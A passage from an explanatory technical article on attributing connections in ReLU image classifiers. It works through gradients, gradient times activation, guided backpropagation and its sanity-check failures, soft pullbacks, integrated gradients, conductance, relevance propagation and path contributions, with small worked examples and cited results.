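This definition makes sense because a ReLU network is exactly linear near almost any input. A small enough change to the image leaves every gate as it was, and while the gates stay the same, the network only adds and multiplies by constants. The exceptions are images that put some neuron's sum at exactly zero, where the slightest change can open or close a gate. Max pooling is also linear near most inputs, since a small change rarely alters which value in a patch is the largest. The chosen image is sometimes called a "fixed point", meaning an input that the researcher holds fixed, though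 in mathematics the phrase usually means a point that a function maps to itself.

### The gradient between two hidden layers

Let the vector $h_l$ hold the activations of layer $l$, with one entry for each neuron at each position. A convolution then amounts to multiplication by a large matrix $W_l$. Let $M_l(x)$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every gate that image $x$ opens and a 0 for every gate that it closes. In a network without biases,

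$$h_l=M_l(x)\,W_l\,h_{l-1}$$

Substituting this formula into itself, from layer $k$ up to a later layer $m$, gives

$$h_m=\underbrace{M_m W_m\,M_{m-1}W_{m-1}\cdots M_{k+1}W_{k+1}}_{J(x)}\;h_k$$

As long as the gates stay fixed, $J(x)$ is constant, so it is the gradient of layer $m$ with respect to layer $k$. The row for a neuron in layer $m$ contains its connections to every neuron at every position in layer $k$, and a single backward pass computes the whole row. Replacing every $M$ with the identity matrix gives the expanded weights.

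Multiplying out the matrices gives the sum over paths. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) write each term as a product of weights, which is the same for every image, times a product of gates, which depends on the image. The gradient and the expanded weights can differ only when a ReLU or max-pooling step lies between the two neurons.

Like the weights, a row of $J(x)$ can be drawn as small grids, one for each earlier neuron. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, but the gates vary, so the same later neuron can have different grids in the corner and in the centre of one photograph.

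### Two inputs to a small network

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one target:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+3x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad z=2h_1-h_2$$

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Sums of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Gates | Gradient of $z$ | Value of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 and 1 | both open | (0, 7) | 7 |
| (1, 3) | 10 and −1 | second closed | (2, 6) | 20 |

At (1, 1) the gradient is $2\cdot(1,3)-1\cdot(2,-1)=(0,7)$, so a small change in $x_1$ has no net effect on the target, although both hidden neurons depend on $x_1$. A small increase in $x_1$ raises $h_1$ by the same amount and $h_2$ by twice that amount, and the two effects on $z$ cancel. At (1, 3) the second gate is closed, so only the path through $h_1$ remains and $x_1$ excites the target.

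The expanded weights are (0, 7) for every input. At (1, 3) they give $z=21$ instead of the true value, 20, because they include the inhibitory term −(−1) = 1 from a neuron that is switched off. Extending the gradient at (1, 1) to (1, 3) gives the same wrong value, because that gradient holds only until $x_2$ reaches 2, where the second gate closes.

### Gradient times activation

A gradient measures what would happen if an earlier neuron changed. It doesn't measure how much that neuron contributes now. A wheel detector may have a large gradient on a photograph without wheels, where its activation is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a measure of the present contribution:

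$$c_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}$$

When there are no biases, these contributions sum to the target's value, because $J(x)h_k$ is the value of the later layer. In the example, the contributions are 0 and 7 at (1, 1), which sum to 7, and 2 and 18 at (1, 3), which sum to 20.

Gradient times activation also avoids the scale problem that affects rankings by weight. If a neuron's activation grows tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink to match, the gradient shrinks with them, so the product doesn't change.

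The sum is no longer exact when the network has biases. Each bias adds its value times the gradient from its neuron to the target, and this remainder belongs to no earlier neuron. It can be large, as in the feather network. On a photograph that activates the feather neuron F, neuron A computes $F-k+kE$, where the classifier's output $E$ is 1. If F is 5 and $k$ is 1,000, the feather neuron contributes 5, the classifier contributes 1,000 and the bias contributes −1,000. A diagram that omitted the bias and drew lines in proportion to the contributions would make the classifier look 200 times as important as the feather neuron.

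That large number reflects a real dependence, since A would fall to zero if the classifier's output dropped from 1 to 0.99. But the output hardly varies across photographs, so it has little effect on which ones activate A. In theory, Satkiewicz and colleagues keep the sum exact by treating each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. They leave the biases out of their pictures, however, arguing that a bias mainly affects which gates open and has no direction of its own in the image. This is reasonable for a picture of what drives a neuron, but the sum is no longer exact.

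The gradient through a closed ReLU gate is also zero, even for the inputs that closed it. For example, the simplified black-and-white detector $\max(0,\,1-c_1-c_2)$ has an activation of zero when both colour signals are 1, and its gradient with respect to each colour is zero as well. Taking the gradient of the detector's sum before its ReLU gives the expected −1 for each colour, but this works only for the target's own gate, not for closed gates in the middle of a path. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a line from a baseline to the image, are one response to this problem.

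### Which input to choose

The definition does not specify which image to use. A photograph from the dataset is the natural choice for studying how the network handled that photograph. For a polysemantic neuron that responds to both cars and dogs, gradient times activation on a photograph of a car shows the connections that matter for cars, and on a photograph of a dog it shows the ones that matter for dogs. The weights contain both sets of connections without separating them. However, every photograph has its own diagram, and somebody has to decide which photographs are typical.

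Using the target's own feature visualization as the input avoids that decision. The image comes from the network itself and is guaranteed to activate the target strongly. But Geirhos and colleagues found a mismatch between optimized images and photographs, so gradients that are exact for an optimized image may not hold for photographs.

An input of all zeros is a poor place to measure a gradient. In a network without biases, every sum is exactly zero, which puts every gate at its threshold, so the gradient isn't defined. In a network with biases, the biases alone determine which gates open. The gradient then describes how the network would react to a very faint pattern on an empty image, which is rarely what anyone wants to know.

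Averaging the gradient over many images weights each path by how often it is open, so the average describes the network's typical behavior better than the gradient at any one image. But effects of opposite sign can cancel. In the earlier example with neurons A to D, the gradient of D with respect to A is 2 when B's gate is open and −4 when it is closed. If the gate is closed on a third of the images, the average is zero, although A affects D on every image. For connections that cancel out in the expanded weights, *Visualizing Weights* suggests using the gradient for one example, the largest gradient that two neurons can reach, or a factorization of the gradients from many examples into a few major cases. The factorization could also avoid the cancellation that averaging causes.

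### Two routes into a CLIP unit

A measurement on CLIP, a model that learns from images and text, shows what can go wrong with the target's own visualization. One version of CLIP processes images with a ResNet whose final layer has 2,048 units. Each unit adds two inputs, both with a weight of 1, and applies a ReLU to the sum. One input is the output of the last convolution, and the other is the same-numbered unit from an earlier ReLU layer, which arrives through a shortcut. When the sum is positive, the gradient with respect to each input is 1, so gradient times activation equals that input's activation.

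Researchers ran each final unit's feature visualization through the network and divided the shortcut's activation by the unit's total input. In one unit, the shortcut carries the signal for the word "you" and the convolution mainly detects bloody wounds. On that unit's feature visualization, the shortcut supplied 99.66% of the input. In another unit, 15% came from a shortcut that responds to American football and 85% from a convolution that responds to babies. About 86% of the units received more than 90% of their input from the shortcut, so the researchers concluded that the network's last block changes most units very little.

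The researchers had doubts about the method, however, and wanted to repeat it with each unit's 100 most activating photographs. Their doubts seem justified. A feature visualization is made by searching for an image that gives a high total, and the search can reach one through one route while neglecting the other. A photograph of a wound with no writing in it might well show the opposite split. The 99.66% figure is therefore evidence of which pattern the search favored, but only weak evidence of how the unit works on photographs. The unit's most activating photographs all showed "you", which is some independent support, but they also come from the top of the unit's range, where the weaker route is least likely to appear.

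### Shattered gradients

Even with a well-chosen image, the gradient may be too unstable to be worth drawing. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest network had a single number as input, a single number as output, and 200 neurons in each hidden layer. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The gradient changed gradually from one input to the next with one hidden layer, but with 24 it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

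Counting paths explains the result. Suppose that there are $L$ layers of $N$ neurons, that each input opens half of the gates in a layer, and that two inputs have a quarter of the gates open in common, as they would if coin flips decided. Each input then has $(N/2)^L$ open paths, and $(N/4)^L$ of them are open for both inputs. Since the weights are random, paths that the inputs don't share contribute unrelated amounts. The correlation between the two gradients is the shared fraction:

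$$\frac{(N/4)^L}{(N/2)^L}=\frac{1}{2^L}$$

The correlation is a quarter for two layers and less than one in a million for twenty. It falls much more slowly in residual networks because many of their paths skip layers and their gates. With batch normalization, the correlation in a residual network of $L$ layers shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. In theory, it is 0.1 for a residual network of 100 layers, or 0.7 if each block's output is scaled down to a tenth. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast in convolutional networks on a set of small photographs.

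The objection is weaker for connection diagrams because the relevant depth is the number of layers between the two neurons, not the depth of the whole network. Even in an untrained network, two neurons separated by two or three layers would have gradients with a correlation of a quarter or an eighth, respectively. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect training to reduce the shattering, but their theory doesn't cover trained networks, so it doesn't show how noisy the gradients of InceptionV1 are.

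A noisy gradient can still be correct. When $x_2$ in the small network rises from 1.99 to 2.01, with $x_1$ at 1, the gradient jumps from (0, 7) to (2, 6), and both values are exact. But each holds only in a region of inputs that may be much smaller than the differences between photographs that people care about. Averaging over many images doesn't necessarily help, because if the gradients are close to white noise, as in a deep untrained network, their average will be close to zero.

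### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Long before anyone had described shattered gradients, researchers had tried to get cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus published deconvolution in 2014, and Springenberg and colleagues published guided backpropagation the same year. Both methods leave the network's ordinary computation alone and change only how a signal travels back from the target. If $r_l$ is the signal at layer $l$ and $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ sets negative values to zero, the rules are

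$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & r_{l-1}=W_l^{\top}M_l\,r_l\\
\text{deconvolution:}\quad & r_{l-1}=W_l^{\top}[\,r_l\,]^+\\
\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & r_{l-1}=W_l^{\top}[\,M_l\,r_l\,]^+
\end{aligned}$$

The gradient blocks the signal wherever the image closed a gate. Deconvolution ignores those gates and blocks negative signals instead. Guided backpropagation blocks both.

In the small network, the target sends a signal of 2 to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$. Both altered rules discard the −1 and return (2, 6) at (1, 1), where the true gradient is (0, 7). They also return (2, 6) for the target $2h_1-5h_2$, whose true gradient is (−8, 11), so the strength of the inhibition doesn't affect the picture. This is a serious loss for a connection diagram. The rules would remove the car detector's inhibition, which is the information that its connections add to its feature visualization.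 They would also remove a neuron that excites the target indirectly by suppressing one of its inhibitors.

### Pictures that ignore the target

Adebayo and colleagues devised a test for such methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the pictures changed. A picture that explains a network's output should change when the layers that produce the output change. Guided backpropagation's pictures stayed the same when the researchers randomized the last layer.

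In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the test on more methods. They found a bug in the earlier code that had kept guided backpropagation's pictures identical even when early layers changed. With the bug fixed, guided backpropagation still failed for later layers, as did deconvolution and most of the other altered rules they tried.

Their mathematical explanation concerns the $z^+$ rule, which several popular methods share. Under this rule, each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, and negative contributions receive nothing. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one:

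$$Z_1Z_2Z_3\cdots\;\to\;c\,\gamma^{\top}$$

Multiplying any vector $v$ by this matrix gives $c\,(\gamma^{\top}v)$, the fixed vector $c$ times a number. The choice of target affects only $v$, so it can change the picture's overall scale or sign but not its pattern.

Two targets and one small matrix are enough to see this happen. Suppose that every layer multiplies the signal by

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

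| Layers passed | Signal from target (1, 0) | Signal from target (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.520, 0.480) | (0.480, 0.520) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two targets have nearly the same picture. If the upper 0.4 were −0.4, the two signals would stay at right angles through any number of layers, because negative numbers keep the targets apart.

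Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They started with pairs of random signals at the top of each network and tracked their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, on the way down. All the altered rules reached at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative signals influence each other. DeepLIFT also converged when they removed this interaction. A form of relevance propagation equivalent to gradient times activation didn't converge. For the rules that converged, explaining a randomly chosen class gave almost the same picture as explaining the correct one. On one photograph, the $z^+$ rule's pictures for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

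The theorem doesn't explain why guided backpropagation fails, because that method clips the signal itself and its backward pass is therefore not a product of matrices. For this case, Sixt and colleagues cite earlier work that found the method tends to reconstruct the input image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a single explanation for guided backpropagation and the rules the theorem covers, based on a cascade of alignment through the layers. On this account, new weights change the picture only to the extent that they disrupt the alignment.

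Sixt and colleagues accept that the altered rules may still be adequate where low-level detail is sufficient, as in finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* cites an observation that many of these rules do well in tests that cover parts of an image. A picture can do well in such tests without any information about which class the network chose, because it can mark an object's conspicuous edges, which matter for almost any class. Convergence to rank one takes several layers, so it may do little harm to a diagram of neighbouring layers drawn with the $z^+$ rule. But the rule discards inhibition at the first step, whichever layers are shown.

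### Softer gates

Satkiewicz and colleagues change the backward pass in a way that keeps the negative numbers. Their soft pullback replaces the gate of each ReLU with a number between 0 and 1:

$$g=\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's sum, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets how gradually it rises. The researchers use $\tau=0.6$ for ReLUs. In max pooling, they share the signal among all values in the patch, giving more to the larger ones. The network's ordinary computation doesn't change.

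The formula uses $\Phi(z/\tau)$ because this is the probability that a neuron's gate would be open if small variations in the image made the neuron's sum vary around $z$ with a normal distribution of standard deviation $\tau$. The soft pullback therefore approximates the average gradient over similar images without running the network on them. The approximation assumes that the neurons' sums vary independently, which is probably not quite true.

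In the small network, the sum at $h_2$ is 1 for input (1, 1) and −1 for input (1, 3), so its soft gates at those points are about 0.95 and 0.05, respectively. The soft pullbacks are about (0.10, 6.95) and (1.90, 6.05), close to the true gradients. At (1, 2), where the gradient jumps, the soft pullback changes smoothly and equals (1, 6.5). All the weights keep their signs, so the soft pullback still includes inhibition, and the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't apply.

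Satkiewicz and colleagues compared four gradient-based methods with pullback versions of them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On the two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG, the pullback versions did better in 33 of 40 comparisons. Infidelity measures how poorly a picture predicts the change in a class score when patches of the image change, so lower is better. On ResNet-50, it was 83.3 for the gradient and 6.0 for the soft pullback. The soft pullback's picture was also more stable. Small changes to the image altered it by up to 12% of its size on average, compared with up to 95% for the gradient's picture.

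Following the pullback for several steps changes an image towards a chosen class. After ten steps, ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostrich. Ordinary gradients mostly produce noise under the same settings. The difference suggests that the network's connections contain coherent patterns but that hard gates break them up.

A softened gradient should score better on infidelity even if the ordinary gradient describes the original image perfectly, because infidelity measures how well a method predicts the effect of large changes, such as replacing whole patches, and the gradient is exact only for tiny ones. Sixt and colleagues' test of whether a picture depends on its target is less favourable to soft pullbacks. On ResNet-50, the correlation between the pictures for the correct class and a random class averaged close to zero for both methods. But the individual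 correlations had a standard deviation of 0.42 for soft pullbacks, compared with 0.23 for gradients, so a typical pair of soft-pullback pictures was more strongly related, whether alike or opposite. When Satkiewicz and colleagues followed the pullback for five steps, the average correlation rose to 0.21. They attribute this to features that classes share, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

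These experiments all connect class scores to pixels, and Satkiewicz and colleagues leave hidden neurons to future work. Between hidden neurons, a soft gate would give some weight to paths that are closed for the given image. That may help in a diagram meant to cover many similar photographs, but the ordinary gradient already gives the exact connections that operate on one particular photograph.

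## Connections as shares of a neuron's activation

Even an exact gradient can misrepresent where a neuron's activation comes from. Suppose an earlier neuron $u$ feeds two neurons, $p=\text{ReLU}(2u-1)$ and $q=\text{ReLU}(u)$, which feed the target $z=3p-2q$. When $u$ is 1, $p$, $q$ and $z$ are also 1. The gradient of $z$ with respect to $u$ is 6 through $p$ and −2 through $q$, so gradient times activation attributes 4 to $u$, although $z$ is only 1. The excess comes from the bias of −1 in $p$, which keeps $p$ at zero until $u$ exceeds ½.

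A connection's strength can also be defined as the part of the target neuron's activation that it accounts for. Researchers choose a baseline, such as a black image, and divide the difference between the target's values on the photograph and on the baseline among the connections, so that the parts sum to that difference. In the example, take $u=0$ as the baseline. As $u$ rises to 1, $p$ stays at 0 until $u=0.5$ and then rises to 1, while $q$ rises steadily to 1. The path through $p$ contributes 3 to the target and the path through $q$ contributes −2, which sum to the target's total change of 1.

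### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a formula that does this for any network. If $F$ is the target, $x$ the photograph and $x'$ the baseline, the integrated gradient of input $i$ is

$$IG_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. With a black baseline, the images along the way are darker copies of the photograph. The integral averages the gradient over these images, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the total change in the input.

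Each small step along the line changes the target by the gradient times the step, summed over all inputs. These changes add up to the whole change, $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. It also holds in networks with biases, because a bias affects where gates open but doesn't change along the line. In practice, a computer adds up the gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true change, and they recommend comparing the two.

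Averaging the gradient along the line also captures effects that the gradient at the input misses when the ReLU is inactive. The simplified black-and-white detector $\max(0,\,1-c_1-c_2)$ has a gradient of zero when both colour signals are 1. Starting from a baseline without colour, its activation falls from 1 to 0 by the halfway point, where both signals are ½. The gradient with respect to each colour is −1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each colour receives −½, and together they account for the fall of 1.

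### From pixels to hidden neurons

A connection diagram needs a share for each earlier neuron. If $h_j$ is a hidden neuron between the image and the target, the chain rule splits the effect of each step into the part that passes through $h_j$ and the part that goes through the rest of its layer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, add up the part through $h_j$ and call it the neuron's conductance. A related measure, internal influence, comes from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. Along the same line of images, the two are

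$$\text{conductance}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,\qquad \text{influence}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha$$

Influence is the average gradient, so it measures how sensitive the target is to the neuron. Conductance also accounts for how much the neuron's activation changes. In the example, the influences of $p$ and $q$ are 3 and −2 for every $u$. If $u$ is 3, then $p$ is 5 and $q$ is 3, and the conductances are 15 and −6, which sum to the target's value of 9. Researchers sum the conductances over all positions to get the conductance of a whole channel.

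Leino and colleagues define internal influence as an average over any chosen set of images, such as all photographs of one class, so it doesn't require a baseline. The images along the line from a baseline are one such set. The target can also be the difference between two class scores. In VGG16, they looked for the neuron that most raised the score for "sports car" relative to "convertible", and in most photographs it responded to the car's roof.

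Influence and conductance can have opposite signs. A neuron that excites the target but is less active on the photograph than on the baseline has a positive influence and a negative conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the positive sign a mistake, because the drop in the neuron's activation lowered the target's value. Leino and colleagues reply that sensitivity and credit are different quantities, and that nobody has shown why sensitivities should add up. For a diagram of which neurons excite and which inhibit, influence seems closer to the usual meaning of those words. Conductance is the natural measure of how much of the target's change each neuron accounted for.

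Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures on InceptionV1. For 100 photographs, they took each measure's ten highest-scoring neurons and correlated the scores with the drop in the class score from ablating each neuron. They also trained classifiers to distinguish five classes using only each measure's highest-ranked neurons, and averaged the accuracy over four sets of classes.

| Measure | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy with 5 neurons | Accuracy with 20 neurons |
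|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

Gradient times activation did best in the ablation test, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the test is biased towards it, because removing one neuron at a time is nearly the same calculation. Conductance did best in the other test, which shows that it finds neurons that distinguish classes, but not that its shares are the right size. On average, ablating 3.7 neurons with high conductance was enough to change the network's prediction, while ablating the ten neurons with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 photographs. Raw activation did poorly in both tests, so a diagram that only shows which earlier neurons are active on a photograph is a poor guide to which ones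 matter to the target.

### Passing relevance back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides up a total, but it works backwards from the target and needs only one image. The target's relevance is its own value. Each neuron then hands its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its sum. In its basic form, with $a_i$ for activations, $w_{ij}$ for weights and $b_j$ for biases, the rule is

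$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{k}a_k\,w_{kj}+b_j}\,R_j$$

In the example with $u=1$, the target passes 3 to $p$ and −2 to $q$. The sum at $p$ consists of 2 from $u$ and −1 from the bias, so $p$ passes 6 to $u$ and −3 to its bias. Neuron $q$ passes −2 to $u$. The total for $u$ is therefore 4, the same as gradient times activation, and the bias has a share of −3. Integrated gradients instead give $u$ a share of 1, because the bias gets no separate share and only affects how late $p$'s gate opens.

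Relevance propagation produces a score for every channel on the way to the pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes *concept relevance propagation*, which uses these scores to follow one channel at a time. The method keeps the relevance of a chosen channel, sets the relevance of the other channels in that layer to zero, and continues backwards. The result shows which lower channels and which parts of the image led to the chosen channel's effect on the output. In the example, choosing $p$ leaves only the 6 that reaches $u$ through $p$.

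In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and colleagues put scores of this kind next to feature visualizations. For one photograph and one class, they multiplied each channel's activation at every position by the gradient of the class score, then summed over positions. A reader could then see what a channel detects and how much it counted for or against the class in that photograph. Biases and closed gates distort these scores, as they do any gradient times activation.

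Another version of the propagation rule, the $z^+$ rule, ignores negative contributions, and Sixt and colleagues found that its scores barely depend on the choice of target. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that relevance propagation can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose two small networks both compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1)+\text{ReLU}(x_2)$. The first has a single hidden neuron for each input. The second has two copies of the neuron for $x_1$, with weights of 3 and −2 instead of a single weight of 1. When both inputs are 1, the $z^+$ rule splits the credit equally in the first network and 3 to 1 in favor of $x_1$ in the second, while integrated gradients give each input 1 in both. The hidden neurons should get different scores, since a diagram is supposed to show how a network is built, but the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ shouldn't depend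 on a duplicate that changes nothing about their effect.

### The contribution of a single path

Conductance gives one number per neuron, which can hide opposing effects farther along. In *Complete Path Contribution*, Liu and colleagues apply the same accounting to each path. For a path through neurons $i_0, i_1,\dots,i_L$, from an input to the target, the contribution is

$$C_{i_0,\dots,i_L}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial a_{i_L}}{\partial a_{i_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial a_{i_1}}{\partial a_{i_0}}\;\frac{da_{i_0}}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

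In a ReLU network, the weights don't change along the line, so they can come out of the integral, which leaves only the gates inside:

$$C=(x_{i_0}-x_{i_0}')\times(\text{product of the weights})\times(\text{fraction of the line with every gate on the path open})$$

For the path through $p$, this is $1\times6\times\tfrac12=3$. Using expanded weights is equivalent to setting the fraction to 1. Using the gradient at the photograph is equivalent to setting it to 1 if the path is open at the end of the line and 0 otherwise.

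The formula is equivalent to an earlier measure, influence paths, from *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020). That paper traced how a language model carries the information that a subject is singular or plural to the verb. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) applied the idea to a transformer. Liu and colleagues also prove that contributions add up at every level of detail. The contributions of the paths through a connection sum to that connection's contribution, those of the connections into a neuron sum to the neuron's conductance, and the conductances of a layer's neurons sum to the change in the target. The contributions of all paths that start at one pixel sum to its integrated gradient.

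The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so a program can't list them all to find the strongest. Liu and colleagues use a best-first search, which builds paths one neuron at a time and calculates an upper limit for every unfinished path. At each point $t$ on the line from the baseline, let $v_t$ be the product accumulated so far, including the size of the step, and $R_t$ the largest product, ignoring sign, that any continuation could add. No completed version of the path can then exceed

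$$|C|\le\sum_t|v_t|\,R_t$$

The program always extends the unfinished path with the highest limit. If a finished path contributes 4 and no unfinished path could contribute more than 3.5, the finished path is certain to be the strongest remaining. The search took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the 100,000 strongest of about $1.5\times10^{28}$ paths in a 12-layer network. A search that followed only the strongest neurons from layer to layer had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as requested to be sure of including the strongest ones, even in a smaller network.

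The search has no guaranteed running time, and the 12-layer run needed 80 GB of memory at its peak. It is also harder to apply to the channels of a convolutional network, because a channel groups neurons at many positions and a tight limit for the whole group is difficult to calculate.

### A quiet neuron and a model retina

Liu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One neuron in the first hidden layer is active on images of the digit 3 but contributes almost nothing to the score for 3. They used path contributions to investigate whether its effects on later neurons are weak or whether they are strong but cancel out.

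Excitation and inhibition nearly cancel across the neuron's $128\times128=16{,}384$ paths to the score for 3, though both are about as large as when the same neuron strongly raises the score for 9 or lowers the score for 8. So a diagram of conductances would leave the neuron out, while a diagram of paths would show many strong connections.

The researchers chose this neuron because it was active but quiet, so they also measured cancellation across the layer, for every combination of digit and score and in three separately trained networks. They divided the total size of all contributions by the size of their sum. In the example with $p$ and $q$, the ratio is 5, since 3 and −2 have a total size of 5 and a sum of 1. The ratio roughly tripled when they split the neurons' contributions by complete paths instead of by single connections. Splitting a number into parts never reduces the total size,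 so the ratio could not have fallen, but arithmetic did not require it to rise this much.

Liu and colleagues also describe the network as sparser in its paths than in its neurons. Fewer than 0.1% of the paths from the pixels account for half of the output, compared with close to 10% of the neurons in a layer. But the network has more than 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% could be over a million, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons. The list of neurons would be much easier to use.

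There are fewer paths to examine in a small convolutional network that Liu and colleagues fitted to recordings from a mouse's retina. The network has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so each output cell has only 256 channel-level paths. Liu and colleagues compared these paths with the cell's instantaneous receptive field, which is the gradient of its firing rate with respect to the input movie. For one cell at its peak firing rate, three of the 256 paths together had a correlation of 0.95 with this field. Correlation ignores overall scale, so the three paths reproduce the field's pattern but not necessarily its strength.

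Both sides of that comparison come from the model. The model's predicted firing rate for this cell had a correlation of 0.57 with the recorded rate, so the paths describe the model better than they describe the mouse. There is some evidence that the paths correspond to real types of cell. Among cells that fire when light increases and cells that fire when it decreases, the average similarity between paths was 0.35 within a type and 0.18 across types.

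To check whether contributions predict the results of an intervention, Liu and colleagues replaced the signal along individual paths of the quiet MNIST neuron with the signal from a black image. The effect of replacing a path depends on which other paths they replace at the same time. For example, if the target is $d=a+b-ab$ and $a=b=1$, then $d$ is 1, and removing either input's path through the product changes the product term from −1 to 0. Counting both removals in full counts the same −1 twice, while path contribution gives −½ to each path. For the neuron's 100 strongest paths, the contributions stayed close to the measured effects, and the differences were much smaller than the variation caused by altering other paths. This is good evidence that the contributions reflect causal effects in that network, although the interventions used the same black baseline as the contributions.

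### Groups of channels that act together

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) introduced CODEC, which looks for groups of neurons in image classifiers whose contributions rise and fall together. They ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through ResNet-50 and computed each channel's contribution, summed over positions, to the score of the predicted class. At every layer, fewer channels had substantial contributions than had substantial activations.

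Contributions can be positive or negative, while activations after a ReLU are never negative. In early layers, a channel that strongly raised the class score in some places usually lowered it strongly in others, but the two effects were less correlated in later layers. A diagram with one net number per channel therefore hides more cancellation in early layers, where the same edge or texture can raise the class score in one part of an image and lower it in another.

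Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the table of contributions. This type of network learns to rebuild each input from a few components. Each component, which they call a mode, is a weighted group of channels. Although the autoencoder was trained without class labels, its modes matched classes better than individual channels did, and better than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle layers.

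Melander and colleagues tested the modes by ablation. When they removed 2% of a layer's channels, taken from the two modes most correlated with the black widow spider class, accuracy on that class dropped sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify only the target class. Modes learned from activations needed more channels for the same effect. They chose the modes and tested them on images from the same validation set, which may make all the results look better but gives neither kind of mode an obvious advantage.

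Melander and colleagues learned the modes from positive contributions only, so the modes show which channels work together to support a class but not which ones inhibit it. They also used only 10 points between the baseline and the image, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary, so the contributions may not have added up exactly. Every target was a function of the network's output, such as a class score or the uncertainty of the prediction. The same method could instead target a hidden neuron, such as the car detector, to find groups of connections to that neuron.

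### The choice of baseline and route

The most serious objection to shares is that they depend on choices the network doesn't determine. In the example with $p$ and $q$, a baseline of $u=2$ gives a target value of 5. Moving to $u=1$ lowers the target by 4, and the paths contribute −6 and 2. Both contributions have changed sign, although the network and the input are the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives a score near zero and contains no signal. For a class score, a black image usually meets both conditions, but an image of random noise might too. For a hidden neuron, black may be a bad choice. The simplified black-and-white detector has its maximum activation of 1 when an image has no colour, so a black image and a grey photograph both give 1. With black as the baseline, the difference is zero, so the photograph's shares sum to zero even though the neuron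 is fully active.

Completeness doesn't settle the choice of route either, because every smooth route satisfies it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the total depends only on the two endpoints, while the way it divides among the inputs depends on the route between them. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it receives all the credit. If the inputs change one at a time, whichever changes last gets the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each of them ½. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

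For hidden neurons, a researcher must also choose whether to draw the straight line between the two images or between the activations they produce in a hidden layer. Suppose the target is $\text{ReLU}(p+q-1)$, with $p$ and $q$ as before and $u$ going from 0 to 1. On the straight line in the input, the target becomes active when $u$ passes ⅔. After that, $p$ rises twice as fast as $q$, so their shares are ⅔ and ⅓. On the straight line in the hidden layer, $p$ and $q$ rise at the same rate, so each receives ½.

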